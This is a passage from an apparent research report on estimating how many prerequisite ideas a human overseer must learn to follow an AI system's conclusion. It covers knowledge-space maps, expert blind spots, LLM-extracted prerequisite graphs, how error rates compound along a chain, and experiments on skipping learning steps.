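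ALEKS also combines the two sources, as Doignon and Falmagne describe. Experts answer the single-item questions, and the resulting map is good enough for schools to start using. The students' answers then replace the expert's for questions about pairs. For items $r$, $t$ and $q$, the mapmakers estimate the probability that a student who fails both $r$ and $t$ also fails $q$, and record a yes when

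$$P(\text{fails } q \mid \text{fails } r \text{ and } t) > \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold they choose. Suppose 2,000 students failed both decimals and equivalent fractions, and 1,960 of them also failed integer addition. The estimate is 0.98, so a threshold of 0.95 would give a yes.

Discarding the sets that a yes answer rules out can leave a state that nobody could reach by learning one item at a time, which would break the axioms of a learning space. In that case the procedure keeps the sets and may discard them later, once other removals have made this safe.

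Doignon and Falmagne report that the answers about pairs removed 99% of the false states from maps with several hundred items, including one for beginning algebra. Nobody has an independent list of the true states for a subject of that size, so the figure is better evidence of how much the map shrank than of how accurate it became. Keeping a false state can make a conclusion look closer than it is, while discarding a true one can make it look further away.

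The ALEKS team had not yet gone on to sets of three items, which Doignon and Falmagne describe as a demanding task. Checking a question about a pair requires students who were asked three particular items, and checking one about a set of three requires students who were asked four. As a rough calculation, if an assessment asked 30 questions drawn at random from 650, about one student in 11,000 would receive any particular three items, and about one in 270,000 any particular four. ALEKS doesn't choose its questions at random, but the data still thin out very quickly as the sets grow. A map of the ideas behind a specialised AI conclusion might have data from only a few dozen learners, so it would have to depend on experts for nearly everything.

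### Inferring prerequisites from answers alone

Some methods use no experts. *DAKS*, a software package by Ünlü and Sargin (2010), includes three versions of inductive item tree analysis, which starts with a table of whether each learner solved each item. For every pair of items, it counts the learners who solved one but failed the other. If no learner who failed $p$ solved $q$, then $p$ may be a prerequisite of $q$.

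In practice there are nearly always a few exceptions, because people make careless errors and lucky guesses. The method therefore builds several candidate maps, each allowing a different number of exceptions, and chooses the one whose predictions are closest to the observed counts. According to *Inductive item tree analysis*, researchers have thoroughly analysed few of the methods for building maps from data, which makes it hard to know when to use which. This method's maps are also plain orders with no alternative routes, so they tend to undercount in the same way.

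Falmagne and colleagues instead include the errors in a statistical model. Each item has a probability $\beta_q$ that someone who has mastered it answers wrongly and a probability $\gamma_q$ that someone who hasn't answers correctly. Consider a person who has mastered only fractions and percentages. The probability that they get decimals, percentages and the ages problem right but the other two wrong is

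$$(1-\gamma_{\text{whole}})\;\gamma_{\text{decimals}}\;\beta_{\text{fractions}}\;(1-\beta_{\text{percentages}})\;\gamma_{\text{ages}}.$$

With careless errors at 5% and lucky guesses at 2%, this probability is about two in 100,000. The predicted frequency of each pattern of answers is the sum of such probabilities over all the states, weighted by how common each state is. A researcher can then remove states from the map and see whether the predictions become significantly worse.

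A large map would need a separate frequency for each of thousands of states. To avoid this, Falmagne and colleagues assumed that each learner follows one of a limited number of paths through the map at their own speed. They applied the model to the answers of 497 high school students. The expert's map had 15 states and 16 paths, but nine states and four paths were enough to account for the answers. The other six states could still be possible, because with 497 students, a state that one person in a thousand occupies would hardly affect the fit.

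Repeated questions offer one way to estimate the error rates. An ALEKS assessment sometimes includes the same item twice by chance, and a student who gets it right once and wrong once has probably made a careless error.

Even with known error rates, learners' answers still don't always show whether one item depends on another or is just harder. Suppose 1,000 learners try two unrelated items, and 950 solve the easy one while 100 solve the hard one. About 95 of those 100 will also have solved the easy item, leaving five exceptions. Now suppose the easy item is a true prerequisite that all 1,000 learners have mastered, but 5% of them get it wrong through carelessness. Again 950 solve it, and about five of the 100 who solve the hard item miss the easy one. The two tables of answers are the same, so no analysis of them could reveal whether the prerequisite is real. Finding out requires answers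 from people who lack the easy skill.

The threshold rule for pairs has a related weakness. If 97% of all students fail $q$, about 97% of those who fail two unrelated items, $r$ and $t$, will fail it too. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule would record a yes for every unrelated pair. Comparing these students with those who solved $r$ or $t$ doesn't fully solve the problem, because people with more schooling tend to do better on everything, so failures on unrelated items will still tend to go together.

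The order of teaching can also create false links, as it may have done between decimals and the ages problem. Collecting more answers from the same schools would only make such a link look more certain. Eppstein expected students in countries with different school systems to have different typical knowledge states. Comparing countries could therefore expose some false links, since a link that is missing in other countries probably comes from the local order of teaching. A link found in every country may still come from a teaching order they all share, and ruling that out would take an experiment in which people try to learn the higher item without the lower.

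### Prerequisites that experts imagine

Experts also make some mistakes consistently in the same direction. Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, asked 67 mathematics teachers and 35 education researchers to rank problems by how hard students would find them. In one problem, students must find a waiter's hourly wage, given that he multiplies it by the six hours he worked, adds $66 in tips, and gets $81.90. Another presents the same calculation as an equation, $x \cdot 6 + 66 = 81.90$.

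Teachers and researchers generally expected the equation to be easier. But in a group of 171 high school students who had studied algebra, 60% solved algebra problems presented as stories and only 29% solved the equations. Many students didn't use an equation for the stories. They subtracted the tips from the total and divided the rest by six, which gives $2.65.

The teachers' rankings matched the order of topics in their textbooks more closely (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the students' results (0.61). Koedinger and Nathan (2004) cite an analysis of ten textbooks, nine of which introduced new topics with symbols and left story problems until later. The teachers may have learned this order from the books, or teachers and textbook writers may have shared a view of mathematics.

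Nathan and Koedinger then tested two possible orders of learning against the sets of skills that students had. They distinguished arithmetic from algebra and verbal problems from symbolic ones, which makes four skills and 16 possible sets. The order with verbal problems first fitted 91% of an earlier group of 76 students, and the order with symbolic problems first fitted 62%. The difference is larger than these percentages suggest, because both include 42 students who had one of the three sets that fit both orders. Among the rest, 27 fitted only the verbal-first order and five fitted only the symbolic-first order.

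Here, the students' answers revealed the experts' mistake even though the students had taken a standard algebra course. The usual order of teaching did not create a false prerequisite, because students had found a method for solving the story problems that nobody needed to teach them. Answers may be less helpful in subjects that people can hardly begin without formal instruction.

More knowledge of the subject can make an expert's judgement worse. Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001), in *Expert Blind Spot*, compared how 39 high school teachers and 30 middle school teachers, who had studied less mathematics at university, ranked six types of problem by difficulty. The middle school teachers' rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with students' results, while the high school teachers' rankings had a correlation of zero. Both figures are rough because there were only six types of problem. But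 *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* reports a similar pattern among 48 people. Those with more advanced mathematical training were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems.

In the QUERY procedure, an expert with this belief would say that a student who fails the equation is practically certain to fail the story problem. The map would then include a prerequisite that doesn't exist. Imagined prerequisites like this make the count too high, because a person who only wanted to work out Ted's wage would seem to need equation solving and everything that comes before it.

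### Steps that experts leave out

Experts also forget to mention things that a beginner needs, which makes the count too low. Much of the evidence comes from surgery. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes an experiment in which three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps based on interviews with three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 10 of the 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions, and 3.6 of the five decisions. Of the actions they did mention, they explained how to perform fewer than four.

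The same three surgeons then took part in a cognitive task analysis, a structured interview designed to draw out what an expert does without thinking. They mentioned 20 of the 46 steps on their own and 31 after prompting. If each step took a beginner twelve minutes to learn, the estimated learning time would be four hours from the unprompted account, just over six from the prompted one, and more than nine from the full list. Even the full list could be too short, because it would omit any step that all the surgeons took for granted.

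Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, studied a different operation, inserting a temporary tube into an artery in the leg. Surgeons who described it from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. A structured interview with one surgeon produced a more complete description than several surgeons did unaided, but with only one interview it is hard to separate the effect of the method from that surgeon's ability.

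Practice probably explains the omissions. As Nathan and colleagues note, beginners work through a task deliberately, step by step, so they can remember and describe what they did. Experts do many of the same steps automatically and remember little of them afterwards.

Teaching the missing steps seems to help. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to a standard lesson on cricothyrotomy or one based on structured interviews with six experts. The group taught from the interviews averaged 17.75 out of 19 when performing the operation on a model, compared with 15.14 for the group given the standard lesson. The groups did not differ significantly on a written test, which fits Gagné's distinction between knowing and doing.

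But the trial probably exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers wrote the scoring checklist from the same interviews as the new lesson, and the two groups had different instructors. The standard group also performed about 80% of the checklist correctly, so a map that treated every step as unlearned after an ordinary lesson would overstate what those learners still needed.

One expert can make both kinds of mistake on the same map. A pharmacist drawing a map for the hospital manager might insist on the equations for how fast the body clears a drug, which the manager doesn't need, and forget that the manager has never learned to read a table of risks. The two errors may not be the same size, so a plausible total doesn't show that the map is right.

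QUERY cannot find a forgotten item, because its questions cover only items already on the list. A better sign of a missing prerequisite is that people who have mastered every listed one still fail, as two of Gagné's seven learners did. Researchers can also compare problems that differ in one respect. Ted's wage and the matching equation involve the same numbers and operations, so the gap between 60% and 29% suggests that working with the notation is a separate skill. Koedinger (2016) recommends combining such data with expert interviews, which cost more and depend heavily on the analyst's judgement.

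### How large an item should be

Even a map with no errors leaves the mapmaker free to choose the size of the items. Here is one skill, adding fractions with different denominators, as three items and as twelve:

| Three items | The same skill as twelve items |
|---|---|
| Find a common denominator | list the multiples of a number; find the multiples two lists share; choose the smallest; notice when one denominator already divides the other |
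| Rewrite both fractions | find what to multiply the old denominator by; multiply the denominator; multiply the numerator by the same number; check that the fraction's value hasn't changed |
| Add and simplify | add the numerators; keep the denominator; find a factor shared by the top and bottom; divide both by it |

For someone who knows none of this, the explanatory distance is 3 on the coarse map and 12 on the fine one, although the amount to learn is the same. If learning it all takes an hour, each item takes an average of 20 minutes on the coarse map and 5 on the fine one.

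Estimates of learning time go wrong when the number of items comes from one map and the time per item comes from another. Twelve items at 20 minutes each would take four hours, while three items at 5 minutes each would take 15 minutes. These estimates differ by a factor of 16, even though neither map is wrong about fractions. An overseer who takes a learning time from published research therefore has to check how large the items in that research were.

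Fine maps represent partial knowledge better. Suppose a learner lacks one of the four small items in each row of the table. On the coarse map they have mastered nothing and need the full hour, while on the fine map they need three items and 15 minutes. But fine maps take more work to draw. QUERY has nine possible questions for three items and 24,564 for twelve, although it can skip most of them.

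Splitting an item is useful only if some people can do one part without the other. An item that regularly takes a week of practice is too large by Gagné's standard, which is that being told how to do it should be enough.

Between these limits the choice is a matter of convenience, whether a teacher makes it or a language model extracts the items from a textbook. Step counts from different maps are therefore hard to compare. A conclusion three steps away on one map may take longer to learn than a different conclusion twelve steps away on another.

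## Drawing the map from texts and proof libraries

The subjects in which an overseer most needs a map often have few experts to interview and no students to test. They do have textbooks and research papers, which a language model can search for prerequisites at little cost. In mathematics, a computer that checks a proof can also record every earlier result the proof uses, producing a map of dependencies as a by-product.

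### How language models extract prerequisites

Many programs infer prerequisites from how similar two concepts are. *ProPRL* (2026) points out that this ignores the direction of a prerequisite. Addition is as similar to multiplication as multiplication is to addition, but children learn addition first. *LearnOpt* (2026) reports that early programs could find the concepts in a textbook with moderate accuracy, but that identifying which concepts depend on which was much harder, and that people usually had to correct the results heavily.

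A language model can answer that question directly. For *Detecting Knowledge Gaps from Conversational AI Interactions Using Curriculum Prerequisite Graphs* (2026), which aimed to spot gaps from the questions students ask, an instructor gave GPT-4 the definitions of two topics at a time from a graduate AI course. GPT-4 then classified whether one was a direct prerequisite for the other. After the instructor discarded ambiguous answers, 47 links remained among 54 topics, so the map must have at least seven unconnected pieces. Many topics would then seem to have no prerequisites, and an overseer using this map would probably get counts that are too low.

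Larger systems work from whole textbooks. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) mapped Chinese school subjects this way in *K12-KGraph*, and Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj (2026) describe the stages of the process in *Curriculum Brain*. Software turns the pages into text and divides it into sections. A language model lists the concepts in each section and the links between them. The system then merges the lists and checks that no chain of prerequisites loops back to its start. Finally, people verify the result.

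Small choices in drawing the map change the number of steps to a conclusion. Language models divide concepts differently from one run to the next, as *LearnOpt* notes, so two maps of the same textbook could put the same conclusion at different distances. In *Incorporating Cognitive Load and Knowledge Transfer for Multi-Domain Knowledge Tracing*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to list the concepts each exam question requires, then give each concept every prerequisite listed for any question about it. If one question about triangles involves percentages, percentages can become a prerequisite for triangles in general.

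### How often the links agree with experts

In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?*, Le and Abel (2025) tested 13 models on 3,196 skills from ESCO, a European catalogue of occupations and skills. They gave each model only a skill's name and description, with no worked examples, and asked it to list the skill's prerequisites. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.83 out of 1 on the main measure of agreement with the experts' lists, with Llama 4 Maverick highest.

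These scores measure how closely the wording of two lists matches, with partial credit for similar phrases, rather than the share of correct links. In Le and Abel's illustration, experts list linear algebra, probability theory, calculus and programming basics as prerequisites for machine learning, while a model lists linear algebra, probability and statistics, coding fundamentals and data structures. The lists look alike, but the model has left out calculus, which could take an overseer months to learn. A second similarity measure ranks the models differently, with Gemini 2.0 Flash fourth on one measure and last on the other.

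*Capture-Calibrate-Coach* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test by scoring the links themselves. GPT-5.2 extracted concepts and prerequisites from the materials of a university computing course, and three experts drew up the correct answers. The F1 score, which combines precision (the share of extracted links that are correct) with recall (the share of correct links that the model found), was 70% for prerequisites when the model had no examples to follow and 76% when it had a few. If wrong and missing links were about equally common, 76% would mean that about a quarter of the extracted links were wrong and a quarter of the true ones were missing. The test covered only one course, and the model scored no better at identifying the concepts, so some of the errors in the links may have started there.

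Experts don't always agree on the right answer either. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*, Itoku, Theil and colleagues (2025) at Amazon gave four annotators 973 pairs of concepts, such as verbal communication and mentoring, and asked whether one was essential for the other. All four agreed on only 22% of the pairs. They then settled on a rule that "essential" meant always necessary, and spent about 50 hours discussing the disputed cases. Their original judgements matched the final answers 69% of the time. Answering "not required" for every pair would have matched 66% of the time.

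The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached an F1 score of 0.76 with a one-sentence instruction and 0.97 with 200 examples from the agreed answers. The improvement suggests that much of the difficulty was in knowing what "essential" meant, which the examples made clear. The annotators also reviewed 16 pairs on which the model still disagreed with them, and sided with the model every time. But they read the model's reasons before deciding, so the review can't show whether the model was correct or only persuasive. An overseer who checks an AI system's map by reading its justification for each link has the same problem.

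Much higher figures are possible when the links are coarse. In *PersonaPath*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that 99.5% of the checked prerequisite links were correct after experts had revised a map extracted by DeepSeek-V3. Those links connect 347 whole textbooks, mostly in the standard order of teaching, and it is easy to agree that one school physics book comes before the next. But an overseer who needs a single idea from the later book may not need everything in the earlier one.

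Some studies ask experts only whether a map looks sensible. In Zhang and colleagues' study, twenty experts gave Claude 3 Sonnet's graph an average of 4.45 out of 5 for educational sense, and rated GPT-5 pro's higher. But a plausible link can be false. Most of the teachers in Nathan and Koedinger's study would presumably have given high marks to a map that wrongly put equations before story problems.

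Producing a map has become much cheaper than checking one. *Curriculum Brain* processes a chapter of the Indian school curriculum for $1.19. Its automatic checks cover the concepts and skills but not the prerequisite links, and its first author, Tamboli, was the only human reviewer.

### The Scientific Contribution Graph

Research papers may cover the ideas behind an advanced AI system's conclusions, which school textbooks will rarely do. In *The Scientific Contribution Graph*, Jansen (2026) extracted 6 million contributions from 655,000 open-access papers and connected them with 36 million prerequisite links. A contribution is a single advance, such as a method, a dataset or a finding, and the average paper makes about nine.

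The program starts with about 120,000 papers on language processing and repeatedly adds whichever missing papers the collection cites most. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads the full text of each paper and lists its contributions. The model then lists what each contribution builds on, according to the paper, with the reference. For each reference, the program searches the cited paper's contributions for the one that matches and links to it. For example, one paper introduced "entailment trees", which show how a conclusion follows from several facts in stages. It cited earlier work on drawing one conclusion from several premises, so the program linked the trees to that task rather than to the whole earlier paper. Each paper takes about 43 calls to the model and costs about ten cents. The whole graph cost about $80,000.

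Jansen checked the stages separately. Jansen listed 163 contributions from 25 papers by hand, and the program missed 22 of them, or about 13%. The published figure is 9% because it divides by a longer list that includes valid contributions the program found. The program also divided contributions differently in more than a quarter of cases, usually more finely, which would raise the number of steps to a conclusion without adding anything to learn.

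In the check on prerequisites, which used 25 contributions, Jansen found 91 prerequisites by hand and the program found 149. Jansen judged ten of the 149, or 7%, to be incorrect, mostly because the connection was weak or the program had reversed its direction. The program missed nine of Jansen's prerequisites but found dozens of valid ones that Jansen hadn't. Jansen's omissions fit the evidence from surgery that experts leave out steps.

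Ten errors are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If the 149 links were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%, and the range should be wider because the links came from only 25 contributions. Jansen had also designed the system and so may have judged borderline cases generously. A second expert, from outside the project, repeated the check on contributions but not the check on prerequisites.

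To check the finished links, Jansen took a random sample of 250 and asked two other models whether each was valid. GPT-5.5 rejected 4% and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 12%. Checks by models can overstate validity. In *From SQL Errors to Concept Gaps* (2026), GPT-4o mini rated 90.7% of the entries in a database course's graph fully valid, while experts rated only 60.9% both valid and meaningful. Jansen used much stronger models, so the gap may be smaller, but nobody has compared their judgments of these links with those of independent experts.

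Some conclusions from AI systems may come without a paper that explains what they build on. A model then has to predict the prerequisites, which is harder than extracting them. Jansen tested this by giving models a target contribution and 100 earlier ones to rank, some of which were its actual prerequisites. A ranking with all the true prerequisites at the top scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.12. On papers published after the models' training data ended, GPT-4o mini scored 0.14 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.48. The correct answers came from the graph itself, so wrong or missing links in the graph may explain part of the shortfall.

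### Mathlib's dependency graph

Mathlib is a library of mathematics written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, analysed the library as it stood in February 2026. It contained 308,129 declarations, mostly definitions and theorems, and 8.4 million links from declarations to the earlier ones they use. Lean records which earlier theorems a proof uses, so no model was needed to infer the links.

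An average declaration has about 27 links, but a reader of the library would see only about seven. Lean adds the other 74% automatically. When a mathematician writes $a + 0 = a$, Lean inserts references to the declarations that specify what "+" and "0" mean for that kind of number. Many of the most used declarations are steps like these, which people rarely think about. The fact that everything equals itself is the second most used declaration (69,580 uses), while the Chinese remainder theorem, a famous result about dividing whole numbers, is not in the top hundred.

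The longest chain of logical dependencies between the library's declarations has 84 layers, while the longest chain of imports between its files, which reflect how people have organised the library, has 153. The file chain is longer because a file can only import another file whole. Suppose a theorem in file A uses a fact from file B, and a different theorem in file B uses something from file C. The files form a chain of three, although the theorem in A doesn't need anything in C. A typical file uses only 1.6% of the declarations it imports, and 17.5% of the imports are redundant because other imports already bring in the same files.

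A map that links whole textbooks has the same flaw. Grouping the declarations by their human-given names produces only eight layers, and about half of the logical links run between groups. Distances measured by file or by name would be very different from distances measured along the logical links.

Explanatory distance counts every item a person lacks, so even the figure of 84, which covers only the longest chain, does not measure it.

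### What a result depends on and what a reader must learn

A person who wants to understand a theorem doesn't need to know everything its proof depends on. A carpenter can use a 3-4-5 triangle to check that a corner is square without knowing how to prove Pythagoras's theorem or its converse. Children measure lengths in decimals long before they could follow the construction of the real numbers from sequences of fractions, although Mathlib's theorems about real numbers depend on that construction. Counting every logical dependency as a prerequisite would add these proofs and the construction to what the carpenter and the children must learn.

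Li, Peng and colleagues found that 44% of Mathlib's links come only from proofs, 8% only from statements, and 48% from both. A reader who accepts a theorem without following its proof can ignore the 44%, along with anything that only those links lead to. An overseer can do this if a computer has checked an AI system's proof. The overseer then mainly has to judge whether the theorem matches the system's claim, which requires understanding the definitions in its statement. If nobody has checked the proof and the overseer must look for a mistake in it, the overseer also has to learn the proof and the ideas it uses.

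Definitions also depend on other definitions. In Mathlib, these dependencies have a median depth of seven layers and a maximum of 60, but a reader can usually stop well before the bottom. For example, someone who knows what a prime number is doesn't have to work back to how Lean defines counting.

The links also record only one proof of each theorem, the one in the library, so they can overcount what readers still need to learn if they know the ideas behind a different proof.

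Logical dependencies can also make the count too low. Mathematical texts contain motivation, historical remarks, analogies and counterexamples, and Lean has no way to record these as dependencies. Li, Peng and colleagues mention that a proof may be easiest to understand after a particular counterexample. The formal definition of a continuous function takes one line, but many students need to see several discontinuous functions before it makes sense. If an overseer can't follow a conclusion without such an example, the count should include the example even though the proof doesn't use it.

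A research paper may build on work that its readers don't need to study, such as a dataset they can take for granted or an older method that the paper improves on. Authors also tend not to cite what everyone in their field knows. A paper on language models seldom gives a reference for matrix multiplication, so a chain of prerequisites drawn from papers may stop before it reaches the basics that an outsider would have to learn first.

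A graph extracted from papers or proofs therefore lists candidate prerequisites. Someone still has to remove the ones this overseer can take on trust and add the background and examples that the sources leave out.

### How errors in the links add up

Small error rates matter because a conclusion may lie at the end of a long chain. If each link is correct with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, all $n$ links in a chain are correct with probability $p^n$. Jansen's 7% error rate gives $p = 0.93$. A chain of 20 links is then wholly correct with probability

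$$0.93^{20} \approx 0.23.$$

The table shows the same calculation for other chains. The 76% row treats the F1 score from the computing course as the share of correct links, and the last row uses the textbook links that experts revised.

| Share of links that are correct | Chain of 5 | Chain of 20 | Chain of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 25% | 0.4% | almost never |
| 93% | 70% | 23% | 3% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 78% |

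A chain with one false link can still be useful, but the false link may affect the count by much more than one. Suppose a map shows 20 items in a single line below a conclusion, each a prerequisite for the one above. The item $k$ links below the conclusion is necessary only if all $k$ links between them are real, which has probability $0.93^k$. The average number of items that the person really needs is then

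$$\sum_{k=1}^{20} 0.93^k = \frac{0.93\,(1-0.93^{20})}{0.07} \approx 10.2.$$

Because of a 7% error rate, the map shows 20 items to learn when, on average, only about ten are necessary.

Missing links make the count too low, because everything below a gap drops out. Jansen's program missed about 6% of the valid prerequisites. At that rate, a chain of 20 items would appear on average to have about 11. Errors from false and missing links may partly cancel over many conclusions, but an overseer who needs one particular conclusion could get a count that is badly wrong in either direction. Real maps are usually less fragile than a single chain. An item often connects to the conclusion by more than one path, so a false or missing link on one of them may make no difference.

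The errors are probably not independent either. The program that built the Scientific Contribution Graph labels each link as high or low confidence. GPT-5.5 rejected 0.7% of the high-confidence links and 9.4% of the others, an overall rate of 4.4%. If errors were independent and occurred at the overall rate, 41% of 20-link chains would be wholly correct. But suppose some fields had only high-confidence links and others only low-confidence ones, in the same proportions as the sample. Then 87% of chains in the first group of fields would be correct and 14% in the second, or 56% overall. When errors cluster, more chains have no errors, but the chains that do have errors contain more of them on average. For an overseer, the error rate in the field they have to learn is more useful than the average for the whole graph.

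Errors can also share a cause. A model that labels one topic a prerequisite for another just because it is taught first may do so throughout a course, and an error about one concept may make every link to it wrong. A second model trained on similar textbooks could repeat these mistakes, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

The distance formula adds its own bias because it uses the route with the fewest missing items. If a map has several routes to a conclusion and one has lost some links, that route will look shorter and the formula will tend to use it. So even if false and missing links were equally common, the reported distance could be too low more often than too high.

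Checking only the links that lead to the conclusion is much more practical than checking a whole map. Itoku and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes to agree on each disputed pair. At that pace, a group of experts could check a chain of 20 links in 80 minutes, while all 36 million links in Jansen's graph would take them 2.4 million hours. The experts would also need to look for missing links and shorter routes. Even then, learners may be able to do without a link that every expert agrees on.

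## Testing whether the steps are really necessary

The direct way to test a prerequisite is to teach people the higher item without the lower one and see how many learn it. Few researchers have done this, and their results seem to conflict. Young children who skip a step in arithmetic usually learn less, and in one case they learn almost nothing. Yet college students have done better after skipping a course their college used to require.

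### What the test requires

If a map lists item $p$ as a prerequisite of item $q$, a researcher can test this with learners who have mastered everything the map requires for $q$ except $p$. The researcher randomly assigns them to two groups. One group learns $p$ and then $q$. The other spends the same time on something unrelated and then gets the same lessons on $q$. Both groups then take the same test on $q$.

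| Without $p$, learners | So $p$ is | Number of steps | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost never learn $q$ | necessary | keep $p$ | keep $p$ |
| learn $q$ less often or more slowly | helpful | drop $p$ | keep $p$ if teaching it saves time |
| learn $q$ equally well | unnecessary | drop $p$ | drop $p$ |

A helpful step complicates the time estimate, which has so far given each item a fixed time. Write $t_p$ for the time it takes to learn $p$, $t_{q|p}$ for the time $q$ takes after $p$, and $t_{q|\neg p}$ for the time $q$ takes without it. Teaching $p$ first saves time when

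$$t_p + t_{q|p} < t_{q|\neg p}.$$

If $p$ takes 12 minutes to learn, and $q$ takes 12 minutes after $p$ but 40 without it, learning both is 16 minutes faster than learning $q$ alone. The explanatory distance is still one item, because the person could learn $q$ without $p$. So the shortest list of items is not always the quickest to learn, even when there is only one route.

Gagné's experiment on number series gave good evidence that the nine listed skills were enough, since six of the seven learners succeeded after he taught them the skills they lacked. But it couldn't show that all nine were necessary, because nobody received the directions for the final task while still lacking a skill. Someone who lacked four skills might have succeeded after learning only two of them. The failed weather hierarchy showed that learning its entries was not enough, but it didn't show whether any of them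 was necessary either.

In 1974, White and Gagné nevertheless considered the validity of hierarchies almost settled. Baroody, Clements and Sarama (2022), in *Lessons Learned from 10 Experiments That Tested the Efficacy and Assumptions*, still called the case for teaching in such sequences "largely unproven". Many studies had confirmed the order in which children usually acquire skills, and others had shown that courses built on such an order work well. But those courses also differed from ordinary teaching in their activities and in how much training the teachers had, so the order might not be why they worked.

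### A step that children could not skip

Baroody, Clements and Sarama work with learning trajectories, each of which consists of a goal, a series of levels of thinking that lead to it, and activities for teaching each level. A level is often larger than an item, so a child who skips a level may be skipping several items.

The clearest result in their series concerns counting. Many preschoolers can count six blocks correctly without realising that the last word, "six", tells them how many there are. Others understand this but, when asked to count out six cookies from a pile of ten, carry on until the cookies run out. The psychologist Karen Fuson had proposed that children must understand the first idea, called the cardinality principle, before they can learn when to stop.

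Baroody, Clements and Sarama (2024), in *Does use of a hypothetical learning progression promote learning*, tested this with 14 preschoolers who had neither skill. Each child had 12 individual sessions of about 20 minutes. In the middle six, seven of the children learned the cardinality principle and practised using it, while the other seven learned to read written numbers. All 14 then had four sessions on counting out, with the same explanations and similar games.

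Two weeks after the lessons ended, six of the seven children who had studied the principle could count out five to seven objects on at least half their attempts. None of the other seven could. If the earlier lessons had made no difference, the chance of all six successes falling in the same group would be about 1 in 215. The child in the first group who failed had answered only 10% of the practice questions on the principle correctly, so she probably never learned it. The children who hadn't learned the principle also made worse mistakes, often just grabbing a handful of objects or pushing the whole pile across.

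A necessary prerequisite should produce this pattern: the children who learned it make progress and the others make almost none. But seven children are so few that, even if a third of such children could learn to count out without the principle, a group that size would sometimes include none of them. An earlier account of the experiment, in the 2022 review, also includes a fifteenth child, who went straight to counting out and mastered it. Baroody and colleagues believed this child had picked up the principle during the initial tests.

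The groups also differed in other ways. The children who learned the principle were about seven months older on average, which is a lot at age four, and they had extra practice in recognising small numbers of objects at a glance. The people who taught and tested the children knew which group each child was in. The COVID-19 pandemic cut the planned sample in half, so a larger trial would be worth running.

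The result may also fit a map with fewer steps. The psychologists Barbara Sarnecka and Susan Carey think the cardinality principle is the only concept a child needs for both tasks. If they are right, the principle and counting out should be one item on the map instead of two. Baroody and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot settle this, because every child who learned the principle also had lessons on counting out. Adding a third group that learned only the principle could settle it. The experiment supports keeping the principle on the map, but not necessarily treating counting out as a separate step after it.

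### Steps that help but are not necessary

The other nine experiments in the series gave less clear results. Seven of the ten compared teaching one level at a time with going straight to the target. The other three gave both groups the same activities in different orders.

| Topic | Children | Comparison group | Result of following the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting out objects | 14 | straight to the target | much better |
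| Counting and number, three experiments | 76, 180 and 20 | straight to the target | no significant difference |
| Shape puzzles | 145 | straight to the target | better by 0.55 standard deviations |
| Arithmetic, gifted children | 25 | mostly levels well above their own | better |
| Arithmetic | 291 | straight to the target | better by 1.20 standard deviations |
| Repeating patterns, two experiments | 16 and 48 | same activities, different order | no significant difference |
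| Measuring length | 189 | same activities, different order | better by 0.32 standard deviations |

The largest experiment, reported in *Comparing the Efficacy of Early Arithmetic Instruction Based on a Learning Trajectory* (Clements, Sarama and colleagues, 2021), randomly assigned 291 kindergartners to two kinds of individual teaching. One group always worked one level above what they could already do, while the other practised problems three levels above their starting point. In the second group, a child who could only add very small numbers would go straight to problems such as working out how many balls a boy bought if he started with 5 and ended up with 11. Both groups had about three and a half hours of teaching.

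Among the children who started at the lowest arithmetic level, 46 of the 93 who followed the levels could solve a problem of this type at the end, compared with 30 of the 114 who had practised only this type, even though the first group had spent less time on it. The published effect of 1.20 standard deviations adjusts for what the children knew beforehand. The unadjusted difference between the groups' average scores was about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is still large for so little teaching.

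But 30 children reached the target without separate lessons on the levels in between, so those lessons were not necessary for everyone. They did save time. Dividing the teaching time by the success rate gives about seven hours for each child who reached the target by following the levels, and over 13 hours for each who reached it directly. An estimate of learning time should therefore include the intermediate levels even if they don't count as necessary steps.

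The experiment cannot show whether those 30 children did without the intermediate skills or picked them up while struggling with harder problems. Testing each child on the skipped levels afterwards would help distinguish the two. A child who can solve the target problem but not an intermediate one doesn't need the intermediate skill. A child who can solve both may have needed the skill but not a lesson on it. In that case, the number of items stays the same and only the teaching plan changes.

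The benefit also depended on where a child started. It was largest, at 0.96 standard deviations, for children who were weak in both counting and arithmetic. Children who were strong in arithmetic but weak in counting showed no clear difference. The same step in a map may therefore be nearly necessary for a beginner and almost useless to someone more advanced. An overseer who knows a neighbouring field may be able to skip steps that a novice should take.

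The shape experiment shows that the choice of test matters too. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Learning Trajectory for Early Shape Composition*, Clements, Sarama and colleagues (2019) had preschoolers fill outlines with smaller shapes for a little over an hour in total over five weeks. On one puzzle like those they had practised, 59% of the children who followed the levels gave a completely correct solution, compared with 35% of those who worked only on target puzzles. The difference was small on puzzles with unfamiliar shapes, and neither group gained much on problems they had to solve in their heads. Clements and colleagues concluded that teaching each level was "useful, but not necessary." For an overseer, mastering an item means being able to handle new instances of it, so a test that uses only familiar examples could make a step look more valuable than it is.

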